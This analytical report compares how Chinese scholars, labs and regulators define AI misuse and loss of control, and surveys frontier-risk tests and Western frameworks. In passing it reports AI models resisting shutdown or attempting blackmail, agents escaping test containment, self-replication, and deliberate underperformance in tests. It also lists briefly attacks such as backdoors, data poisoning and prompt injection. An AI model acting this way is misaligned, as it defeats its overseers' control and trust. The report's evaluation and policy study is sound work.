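The most explicit Chinese definition of AI loss of control is in a university glossary that a scholar of military law wrote for unofficial talks with Americans. The definition is broad enough to cover a faulty booking program at a hospital. Tsinghua's collection of essays on misuse does not define "misuse", and the essays use the word for quite different things.

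### The glossary talks between Tsinghua and Brookings

CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. These are "Track II" talks, in which experts meet without speaking for their governments. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) explains that each team wrote its own list of definitions because the two wanted to know exactly what the other meant. Neither had to soften its wording to reach agreement, so the separate lists are better evidence of how each side thinks than a joint list would be.

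The twelfth round, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, covered terms for risk. The two sides proposed 20 terms and then each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its own list a month later, presumably the same ones. They seem to include "existential risk", "AI controllability" and "out of control AI-powered military crisis". The last term describes a crisis that is out of control, whether or not the AI is. A government could cause one by using an AI weapon that worked perfectly, if governments could no longer tell which of their own actions would escalate the conflict.

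The second part of the Chinese glossary has one entry, on loss of control. Li Qiang, the military law scholar, dated it 28 December 2025, and CISS posted it on 20 January 2026. Brookings added one term to its own list the same day, evidently loss of control. The Brookings list still has no entry on misuse.

### Li Qiang's definition of loss of control

Li found no settled Chinese definition of loss of control and proposes one with two conditions. In the English version from CISS, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate "in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if people cannot exercise "effective oversight and intervention" over it. The Chinese text joins the conditions with 或者 ("or"), so either is enough.

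Under the first half of the definition, an AI system is out of control whenever it doesn't do what people intended, even if they can stop it at any time. Suppose a bug makes a hospital's AI booking program schedule two operations in the same room at the same time, and staff notice, correct the list and switch the program off. That program would count as out of control, and so would a spam filter that deletes a wanted email.

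The Brookings entry has a stricter definition, requiring that people be "unable to direct or oversee an AI system". The hospital case clearly does not meet this requirement. The entry lists misalignment as one possible cause, along with a system's ability to deceive people, improve itself or copy itself. Li considers a system out of control as soon as it pursues the wrong goal, even if people can still intervene.

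The second half of Li's definition also covers some systems that behave well. For example, a trading program might earn the profits its owners want but trade too fast for anyone to check its trades or step in. Under Li's definition, it would be out of control even if nothing had gone wrong. That seems right, since the owners would discover a fault only after losing money.

A capable system that obeys a criminal is harder to classify. Suppose a fraudster downloads an open model, removes its guardrails and has it write thousands of scam letters to pensioners. Neither half of the definition applies to the fraudster, because the model pursues the goal he gave it and he can stop it at any moment. But both halves apply to the developer, who never intended fraud and cannot reach the copy on the fraudster's computer. Li refers only to 人类 (humans) and 人 (people) and does not specify which people count.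 If developers count, much of the misuse of open models is also loss of control.

One of Li's examples suggests that they do. Under his definition, he quotes the Framework's entry on weapons knowledge, in which the model may be doing exactly what a terrorist wants. His other example, from a 2025 white paper on agents, fits the definition better. An agent leaves its planned course because someone specified its goal badly, it manages its resources badly or it drifts as it evolves, and the physical consequences are unpredictable.

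The glossary ends with a diagram that plots the level of control against risk, with absolute control and loss of control as the extremes. Li evidently thinks of control as a matter of degree, but his definition of loss of control doesn't include degrees. Under that definition, the booking program and an AI that copies itself across the internet are equally out of control.

### Two tests from international law

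Li also offers two legal tests of control that readers might apply to AI by analogy. Courts developed them to decide when a state is responsible for the actions of fighters it supports. The International Court of Justice used the stricter test, "effective control", in 1986, and did not hold the United States responsible for violations of the laws of war by Nicaraguan rebels it had financed, trained and equipped. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the looser test, "overall control", in 1999.

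In Li's summary, a state has overall control of an armed group if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions and also pays for, trains or equips the group. Effective control requires proof that the state directly ordered the specific acts. He suggests replacing the armed group and the individuals in these definitions with "the AI system".

For example, a company might train and run an AI agent to handle customers' orders, give it access to the payment system and plan its work. If the agent then refunds every customer without being told to, the company has overall control of the agent but not effective control of the refunds.

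The analogy works for deciding who should be liable. A company that trained, equipped and directed an agent should not escape responsibility just because it never ordered the particular act, and the overall control test supports that conclusion. The analogy would also suit armies, the main concern of the talks. Li replaces only the party under control and keeps the state as the controller, so the analogy fits a government's drones better than a company's chatbot.

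It works badly for deciding whether a system is out of control. People use agents so that they do not have to order each step, so under the stricter test they would lack effective control of nearly everything an agent does, including its good work. The looser test is too easy to meet, because the company could satisfy most of it while the agent ignored a command to stop. Both tests concern what the controller did beforehand. A commander who orders an attack and then loses radio contact has effective control in law, but he cannot call the attack off, and the second half of Li's own definition is about that ability.

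### Misuse by non-state actors

The March 2026 collection by 鲁 and colleagues followed two meetings in Munich that February, one with Brookings and one with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss organisation that mediates in conflicts. Xiao Qian names four routes by which non-state actors might misuse advanced AI:

- cyberattacks
- disinformation and the manipulation of what people believe
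- work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- machines that AI guides wholly or partly on its own

Xiao acknowledges that the evidence for these routes is uneven. AI companies have found attackers using their tools in real cyberattacks. But she notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, one of her main sources, mostly discusses possible threats and does not detail cases carried out by non-state actors. Her evidence on weapons comes from tests by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which the would-be weapon makers were fictional. She concludes that the danger comes from the spread of capabilities, so it does not depend entirely on anyone's intent.

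Xiao thinks that governments and experts now broadly agree that disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term risks, that CBRN attacks are unlikely but would be extremely serious, and that AI should always remain under "meaningful human control". They still disagree about whether to assess risk by the actor's intent or by the effects on the whole system. An official focused on intent would look for terrorists and try to keep AI from them, while one focused on effects would ask what happens once a capability is widely available, including to careless people. Xiao connects this dispute with the one between AI safety and AI security, but does not say who holds which view.

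Her own proposals mostly follow from the second approach. She would let developers release general reasoning and coding abilities openly, but restrict models that have shown CBRN-related abilities or advanced deception. She sees the danger of open models in the fast and uncontrolled spread (快速且缺乏控制的扩散) of particular abilities, not in openness itself. This resembles the Framework's idea of knowledge slipping out of control, though she discusses it as misuse.

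Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that an AI tool for biological design becomes highly dangerous only where laboratory supervision is weak, people can obtain materials across borders, and practical know-how circulates online. He calls this "context risk" (情境风险), as opposed to "capability risk". On his account, a government could reduce misuse by inspecting laboratories, without changing the model.

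The essay by Sun Chenghao, a researcher at CISS, cites the most real-world cases. He describes terrorists' use of language models as scattered and experimental so far. In a clear case of misuse, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video after the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall in which an AI-generated newsreader announced the claim of responsibility.

Sun also lists a less clear case under terrorists' misuse of AI, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after weeks of talking to a chatbot he had set up as his girlfriend. Sun writes that the chatbot kept reinforcing Chail's grievances and violent fantasies, and finally pushed him towards real violence. But no terrorist group was using the chatbot, and the harm Sun describes came from the chatbot's effect on its user. By Li's definition the case would be loss of control,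 since nobody who built the service can have intended it to encourage an assassin.

Li's essay in the collection goes furthest in the other direction, towards attacks on the AI itself. He lists nine methods of misuse.

| Method | What it involves | Is AI the target or the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement hijacking | Distorting the requirements for a system to get around safety design | Target |
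| Data poisoning | Contaminating the data a model learns from or works with | Target |
| Privacy theft | Collecting sensitive data without permission | Unclear |
| Evading data tracing | Deleting collection records to escape compliance checks | Unclear |
| Back doors | Hiding a malicious trigger in a model's parameters | Target |
| Evasion attacks | Building inputs that slip past a model's checks | Target |
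| Prompt injection | Giving a model malicious instructions so that it produces harmful content | Both |
| Model theft | Gaining access to a model's weights or design without permission | Target |
| Evading monitoring | Hiding an attack from detection | Unclear |

Li took the list from a 2025 white paper by the China Information Security Evaluation Center, a government body that tests systems for weaknesses, which probably explains its focus on attacks. Xiao's routes describe what wrongdoers want to achieve, while most of Li's methods start with breaking into or corrupting a system. The two lists are compatible, but a government that used only Li's would overlook a terrorist who got help from an intact model just by asking.

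Two of the methods, collecting data without permission and deleting the records, sound more like a company cutting corners than a terrorist plot. They still fit Li's account because he counts companies as non-state actors. But including companies makes two of his other statements hard to reconcile. He writes that non-state actors can hardly ever use advanced AI responsibly, and a few pages later he praises the safety measures of Tencent and Alibaba.

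Lu Chuanying of Tongji University gives a case in which misuse leads to loss of control. A group might plant a back door in an AI model inside a nuclear command system and use its partial control of the model to blackmail a state. The state could then no longer rely on its own oversight of the system, so the second half of Li's definition would apply, even though people had deliberately caused the problem.

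### Xue Lan's three kinds of risk

Xue Lan, one of China's best-known scholars of AI governance, divides the risks of AI into three kinds in a People's Daily interview that Pekingnology (2026) published in English. They are malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic risk, meaning the effects of AI on different parts of society. He calls loss of control the most concerning. He says misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear, while systemic risk is only starting to, because society has not yet adopted AI on a really large scale.

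Xue does not define loss of control, but he describes a case that must never happen, in which an AI keeps improving itself without human engineers and nobody can know how capable it will become. This is a failure of oversight, and a much narrower idea than Li's because it excludes cases like the booking program. Xue wants humanity to keep "ultimate control" of AI systems and never delegate value judgements to them. He also objects to the companies that build large models pushing society along without giving it a say in the direction. In that case citizens lose control to a company, which could happen even if its models did everything the company wanted.

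The interview appeared in a Party newspaper about two weeks after Xi's speech in Shanghai, and Xue praises the leadership's foresight several times. He would not have contradicted the speech in that setting. But Xue ranks loss of control above misuse, which Xi had not done, so the ranking is probably Xue's own.

### CAICT's ranking of loss of control

CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, ranked the danger much lower in an AI safety report published on 24 November 2025, which Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, summarises. CAICT proposes setting priorities by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is.

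CAICT gives high priority to severe and likely risks that already appear in current systems. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely but do less harm. CAICT gives "medium-low" priority to self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. The harm would be very severe, but CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term and considers the technology immature. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Only minor or experimental risks, such as those from applications still in trials, rank lower.

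CAICT's ranking uses "loss of control" narrowly, to refer to AGI. Li's definition also covers a chatbot that leaks customers' data because of a fault, which CAICT ranks as a medium priority. The ranking therefore doesn't by itself show that China cares little about loss of control in Li's broader sense.

The estimate of likelihood is the weakest part. In a second report two months later, CAICT wrote that the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate. The probability of an AGI escaping human control must be at least as hard to calculate, since nobody has built an AGI. CAICT's evidence of emerging self-awareness was also thin. It cited AI agents that had conversed in a non-human language, but two programs could do that simply because it was faster.

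CAICT's January 2026 report makes loss of control look less remote. It mentions 技术失控 (technology out of control) as the extreme case, after errors of judgement and failures of value alignment. It also describes 行为不可控 (uncontrollable behaviour) in existing models, citing foreign tests in which models resisted being shut down or tried blackmail to prevent it. The report thus uses one term for the extreme case and another for what may be early signs of it. Six months later, Xue said that loss of control had already begun to appear, which is easier to reconcile with this report than with the November ranking.

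CAICT's January report joins 滥用 (misuse) with 误用 (mistaken use) when it discusses open-source models. It cites KawaiiGPT as an example, a black-market hacking chatbot that people could install in under five minutes, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, adds that one analysis found such tools technically underwhelming.

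### How close the authors are to government

CAICT is the closest to the government, since it belongs to a ministry. According to ChinAI, the four people who wrote the January report have affiliations that include CAICT, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. CAICT's president also gave a lecture to the Politburo that month. Xue works at a university, as dean of Schwarzman College and of an institute for international AI governance, but he chaired the expert committee that wrote the 2019 governance principles.

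CISS is a university think tank that takes on research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, according to the collection by 鲁 and colleagues. This work gives its staff, including Xiao and Sun, a route to officials, but it does not show that any ministry ordered the glossary or the essays. Li, Lu and Qi teach at other universities, and the sixth author, Zheng Lefeng, is a doctoral researcher. Their biographies list no government posts.

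The CISS papers are also written for foreign readers. The glossary is bilingual, and two of the six essays first appeared on the Brookings website. The papers are good evidence of which dangers Chinese experts are willing to discuss with Americans, but weaker evidence of what those experts tell a ministry in private. Li based his definition partly on the Framework, which is an example of officials influencing scholars.

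Even CAICT's priorities can differ from the government's. Its November report does not discuss CBRN weapons, according to AI Safety in China. Three days after the report came out, the State Council's information office published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent".

In other cases, experts discuss AI risks in more detail than official texts do. In the same month, experts working under the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed emergency procedures for suspending dangerous AI experiments across borders, but the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

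Scholars' proposals can be good evidence of what the law lacks. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of a model AI law, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival. His request suggests he thinks the State Council does not already have this power. He also acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now.

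## Company commitments and laboratory tests in China

People who test AI models need narrower definitions than scholars do, because they must decide which behaviour to look for and how much of it is too much. Since 2025, Chinese testers have mostly taken misuse to mean that a model helps someone attack computers, handle dangerous biology or chemistry, or manipulate people. They have tested for loss of control by checking whether models deceive, copy themselves or pursue goals their developers did not set. Some researchers have proposed thresholds at which a developer should hold a model back, though no Chinese regulator appears to enforce them.

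### Four risks in the Shanghai framework

The most developed scheme is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published it in July 2025 and issued version 2.0 a year later. AI45Lab's project website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, defines four kinds of risk.

| Risk | Source of the threat | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
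| Misuse | Malicious outsiders | Deliberate use of a model's abilities to harm people, organisations or society |
| Loss of control | A model's tendency to undermine control | AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it |
| Accident | Human error or a model's misjudgment | Failures in safety-critical infrastructure that can set off further failures |
| Systemic | A mismatch between technology and institutions | Effects of widespread use that go beyond what any single model can do |

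The laboratory's "misuse" is close to 恶意使用 (malicious use), because it requires intent to harm. It would exclude much of what the CAC targeted in its 2025 campaign, including unfiled chatbots and missing labels. It would also exclude an amateur's request, made out of curiosity, for a model's help with a dangerous experiment.

The laboratory also uses "loss of control" more narrowly than Li Qiang, who counts any system that fails to do what people intended. For the laboratory, people must also have no clear way to regain control, which excludes a hospital booking program that staff can correct and switch off. If an AI system in a power grid failed because it misjudged the load, the laboratory would call the failure an accident, whereas TC260 called such failures loss of control in 2024.

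The laboratory distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work against the people in charge, from a passive form, in which people gradually give up oversight. The passive form doesn't fit the source of threat listed in the table, since a company can stop supervising a model that has never resisted anyone. It is also hard to test, because the tester would have to examine the company as well as the model.

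### Red lines and yellow lines

In the Shanghai framework, a red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning, a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. To draw the lines, assessors consider where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm through it, and which abilities the harm would require. For example, a model that writes persuasive messages is more dangerous on a public service with no checks on its users than in one firm's help desk, even though its abilities are the same.

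The lines divide models into three zones, and Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the consequences of each.

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model and how |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is adequately reduced |

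The red zone is stricter in one respect than the CAC's rules on generative AI, which don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. The laboratory would have the company stop developing such a model if it fell in the red zone. But the framework is voluntary, and the laboratory has no power over the companies whose models it tests. The lines also depend on scenarios, so a test score alone doesn't determine a model's zone.

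### The tests of July 2025

The laboratory tested 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025, and none crossed a red line. Eight were from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, nine were American and one was French.

| Area | What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into practice servers; turning a software weakness into a working attack | All green |
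| Biology and chemistry | Hazardous knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, refusal of dangerous requests | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most yellow |
| Deception | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to follow the developer's | All green |
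| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several agents cooperating in fraud | No zone |

The first three areas fit the laboratory's definition of misuse, and the next three fit active loss of control. The laboratory classed collusion as a systemic risk and did not assign it a zone. None of the seven areas covers accidents, so the tests leave out faults in ordinary working systems, which much Chinese writing includes under 失控 (loss of control).

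For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone, and it wanted a more detailed study of how an attack might unfold before saying more. A knowledge test cannot show whether a model that knows a great deal about a pathogen would also give a terrorist the help he lacks.

A green result on self-replication may also reflect a model's lack of skill rather than a lack of inclination to copy itself. The laboratory's tests of general ability suggest that skill mattered. On GAIA, a set of multi-step tasks that require tools, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2 and DeepSeek-R1 50.3, while the smallest Llama model scored 4.9. A model that fails nearly all such tasks probably could not install itself on another machine even if it were inclined to, so its green result is poor evidence about more capable models. The models that reached the yellow zone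 for self-replication were reasoning models.

The laboratory also found that newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion, although all of them were still rated green on cyber offence.

Thirteen of the 18 models, including all the Chinese ones, were open, so anyone could already download them. The laboratory's remedy for a yellow result is controlled deployment, which the developers of those 13 could have used only if they had known the result before release.

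### What changed in the 2026 tests

Shanghai AI Lab published version 1.5 of its test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February 2026. It covers five of the seven areas, omitting collusion as well as biology and chemistry, where the 2025 results had been hardest to interpret. The researchers made the cyberattack scenarios more complex and tested how well newly released models persuade one another. They also proposed and tested countermeasures, whereas the 2025 report had mainly measured the risks.

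The heading "uncontrolled AI R&D" covered different problems in 2025 and 2026, so the two years' results under it are not directly comparable. In 2025 it meant a model that secretly pursued its own goal during development. In 2026 the researchers concentrated on "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools. This can happen without a secret plan, and it resembles the drifting agent in the white paper that Li quotes.

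Shanghai AI Laboratory also worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on PACEbench, a more realistic test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that the seven models tested could exploit some single weaknesses but did much worse on networks of several machines, and that none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that current models were not yet a significant threat in real attacks.

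That conclusion was soon out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test that was supposed to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The next month, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute that was also supposed to contain it, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

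*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes another set of frontier risk evaluations, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

### The problem of open models

Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework has red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For a model in the yellow zone, the framework recommends that developers check who their users are, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and oversee where people deploy it. Developers can no longer do any of these things once they publish a model's weights.

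*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a companion framework for open-weight models from Concordia AI and Z.AI, a model developer that grew out of Tsinghua University. It argues that an open model should count as having crossed a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. This is because a skilled team can remove the open model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users can then run without special skill. The framework therefore recommends that testers measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after altering it, since tests of the model as released show only the least it could do.

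The companion adds society's resilience to the three things assessors already consider. A model could then be acceptable in a country with good cyber defences and screening of DNA orders, but unacceptable in one without them. This is sensible, but developers publish weights to the whole world at once, so the standard would presumably have to suit the least prepared country.

The paper also recommends scrutinizing each release in proportion to the extra risk it adds. A model more capable than the best closed ones would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while a model well below them would need only simplified tests and industry self-governance. A Chinese developer whose model trailed the best American ones could use this rule to justify lighter testing, even though the paper calls for lower thresholds for open models. The paper partly anticipates this problem by warning that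 small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

| Zone | What the developer of an open model should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Publish the weights, if altered versions would also be acceptable |
| Yellow | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted users |
| Red | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

If a released model is later found to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot take it back, and the response depends on others, such as the sites that host copies.

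Tse and colleagues give Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. In August 2026 the company, citing dual-use risks, let vetted security partners examine the model before widening access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations were complete. This is a case of a Chinese developer holding a model back over possible misuse, but the account rests on the company's own statement, and Z.AI employees helped write the companion that praises it.

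The companion also supports one of TC260's measures against weapons, filtering training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later tampering far better than models that developers had tried to make safe after training. Filtering did not hurt performance on unrelated tasks, but that result does not show how much it would hinder legitimate work in biology.

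### Why the companion omits loss of control

The companion's list of risks covers misuse and accidents but not loss of control. Tse and colleagues say they left it out because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control worse than with closed models, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. This claim only compares open and closed models, so they could still consider both dangerous.

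It is still unclear whether open models pose a greater risk of loss of control. The owner of a closed model can switch it off for everyone, but no one can do that for an open model that has started to misbehave on thousands of machines. The authors themselves say that an open release cannot be reversed. But the Kimi K3 case is weak evidence that openness is to blame, since closed American models have also escaped test environments.

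The first misuse risk the companion lists is "loss of visibility for developers", meaning that developers can no longer see how people use a model after its release, or stop them. Li's definition could count this as loss of control, but Tse and colleagues are concerned about it because it makes abuse easier.

### Concordia AI's monitoring

Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models in occasional rounds, while Concordia AI has set up a platform to track models over time. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers around the world. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the results and reports that the highest risk index any model had reached rose over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control.

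These figures track the riskiest models, so one high-risk release can raise them while most models stay the same. Results differed widely between developers. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the three misuse areas, while the index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. The sharp rise in loss-of-control risk that Concordia singles out came from Grok, a family of models made by the American company xAI.

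| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2 | Exploiting software weaknesses | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Hacking exercises | Top score rose from 25 to 40 |
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 40% of models refused over 80%; 35% refused fewer than half |
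| SOSBench-Bio | The same | 15% of models refused over 80%; 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemistry questions | 30% of models refused over 80%; 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 ways of tricking a model | 40% of models scored above 80; 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80; 30% scored below 50 |

The two biology tests measure the same thing but produce quite different results. Two in five models refused reliably on SciKnowEval, compared with fewer than one in six on SOSBench-Bio. If a regulator required an 80% refusal rate, the number of models that passed would depend on which questions it chose.

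The models' greater knowledge makes their weak refusals more of a concern. Four models did better than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. Reasoning models scored far higher on capability than other models but were only about as safe, so the gap between capability and safety had widened. Open models were generally about as safe as closed ones, except in biology, where their safety scores were notably lower.

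The evidence on loss of control is more indirect. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions to its supervisors. That is plausible, but a model that lies under pressure can still be easy to switch off. MASK tests for dishonesty, which would make loss of control harder to notice, but a low score doesn't show that anyone has lost control. A 50% rise in the index therefore doesn't mean that an escape has become 50% more likely.

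Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, two days after Xi's speech there. Concordia's publication AI Safety in China reported in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Even if part of the rise came from changes to the platform, the green results from 2025 are no longer a good guide to current models.

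### CAICT's test of coding models

In November 2025 CAICT published results from tests closer to everyday misuse. They covered 15 open models that write computer code, all from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. The testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. They rated one model's risk "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high. "Controllable" here means the best grade, which differs from the word's several other meanings.

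According to AI Safety in China, the models gave the worst results when asked to write code from a description. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when faced with more sophisticated attempts to trick them, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

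These figures are good evidence that the safeguards were weak, especially since the testers included people with no training. They are weaker evidence of how much harm would follow, because a beginner can also find attack code online and CAICT's figures don't measure how much the models add to what is already available. The overall grades also combine misuse with malfunctions such as faulty code and invented facts, so a medium grade doesn't by itself show that a model is easy to misuse.

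CAICT did not run a comparable test for loss of control, which it had ranked a medium-to-low priority in the same month. It observed that Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. The tests that a chatbot must pass before launch fit that description, but the Shanghai tests and Concordia's monitoring do not.

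### What 17 companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments under the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up risk management teams, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and carry out red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model cause harm. Red-teaming is the most useful of these promises for addressing misuse, because it can find weaknesses like those in the coding models before criminals do.

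The commitments are less detailed on loss of control. The companies promised to support research into the safety of advanced AI, but did not set a capability level at which they would stop developing a model or delay its release. A company could therefore release a model that Shanghai AI Laboratory would put in the red zone without breaking its commitments.

Public disclosure since then has been limited. The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, found no public safety framework at three of the eight developers it compared in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The three appear to be DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud, judging by the order of companies in the institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited five developers, all American, with publishing and updating fuller frameworks. Approaching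 American and European compliance deadlines gave them a reason to do so that may have been weaker for Chinese companies.

A company without a framework may still run tests. Chinese developers submit the results of their filing tests to the regulator, and they may run others in private. Some information has also been published in other forms. Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* as an example of peer review, and repeat its warning that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still trick the model. Z.AI went further: it staged the release of GLM-5.3 and helped write the companion on open models. But the companion consists of recommendations to the whole industry, and Z.AI did not promise in it to follow them.

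### Official ties without official thresholds

Most of the evaluators have some connection to the state. CAICT belongs to a ministry and has a central role in national AI standards and in the companies' safety commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory has government backing, and China Daily reported that its researcher Wang Yingchun explained TC260's Framework on the CAC's website. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute co-wrote ForesightSafety Bench and leads an AI safety programme at the CAC's World Internet Conference. Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise, though it works closely with the Shanghai laboratory and with Z.AI.

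These ties do not make the laboratory's tests policy. The national standard for filing chatbots does not test for deception or self-replication, so it does not use the laboratory's thresholds for them. In version 2.0 of its Framework, TC260 asks for an AI safety assessment system, but it grades risks on its own five-level scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature in China and elsewhere, which would give a regulator good reason to wait.

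The closest thing to official support is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set capability thresholds in advance, and keep the ability to take over from, limit, roll back or shut down a system. Contributors included people from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. But the report proposes no thresholds and states that it does not represent the position of any institution or country.

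That report also separates misuse from loss of control differently from the Shanghai framework. It puts misuse and crime in one category, which it describes as among the most pressing dangers today. It puts the spread of dangerous capabilities under catastrophic risk, along with loss of control, deception and self-replication. TC260 had similarly described weapons knowledge as slipping out of control. The Shanghai tests, by contrast, would count a model's help with a biological weapon as misuse.

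China is drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, which could still set binding thresholds. According to *The Standard*, China relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. Under such a system, regulators probably could not hold a company to a limit on self-replication or deception unless a standard included it.

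## Comparison with European, British and American usage

Most Western texts on advanced AI classify its dangers by where the fault lies. They call the danger malicious use when a person intends harm and malfunction when the system itself goes wrong, with loss of control as the most serious kind of malfunction. Chinese laboratories have adopted much of this scheme, but Chinese regulators have not. Western texts and Chinese regulators would use the same term for fraud with a cloned voice, but different terms for a terrorist learning from a chatbot how to make a weapon.

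### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has the closest thing to a common Western definition. The report, which a panel led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, divides risks into three groups. Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

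The adjective "malicious" specifies that the harm is intended, which 滥用 (misuse) leaves open. An amateur who causes harm through ignorance therefore has no obvious place in the scheme, except under unreliable systems if a fault in the AI contributed.

Under the panel's definition of loss of control, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes in full, general-purpose AI systems must "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The hospital booking program that counts as out of control under Li Qiang's definition would meet neither condition.

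The word "anyone" matters when a fraudster runs a stolen or downloaded model on his own computer. The model is under the fraudster's control, so the case counts only as malicious use. Under Li's definition, it could also be loss of control by the developer.

The panel changed the second condition after its 2025 edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources. The definitions used by Shanghai AI Laboratory and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) are almost identical to the panel's older one. The new condition is easier to apply to some cases. For example, if the only way to stop a runaway agent were to shut down a country's data centres, the agent's operator would have a clear path to regaining control, but an extremely costly one.

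### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the part on safety and security. According to CSET, providers must always assess four risks:

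- CBRN threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The code does not list misuse as a risk. Three of its four risks mostly concern what people do with a model, but the code names them by the harm, which avoids the question of intent. The CBRN entry covers accidents as well as attacks. A provider that followed the code would therefore have to consider the careless amateur, who does not fit clearly into any of the groups in the international report.

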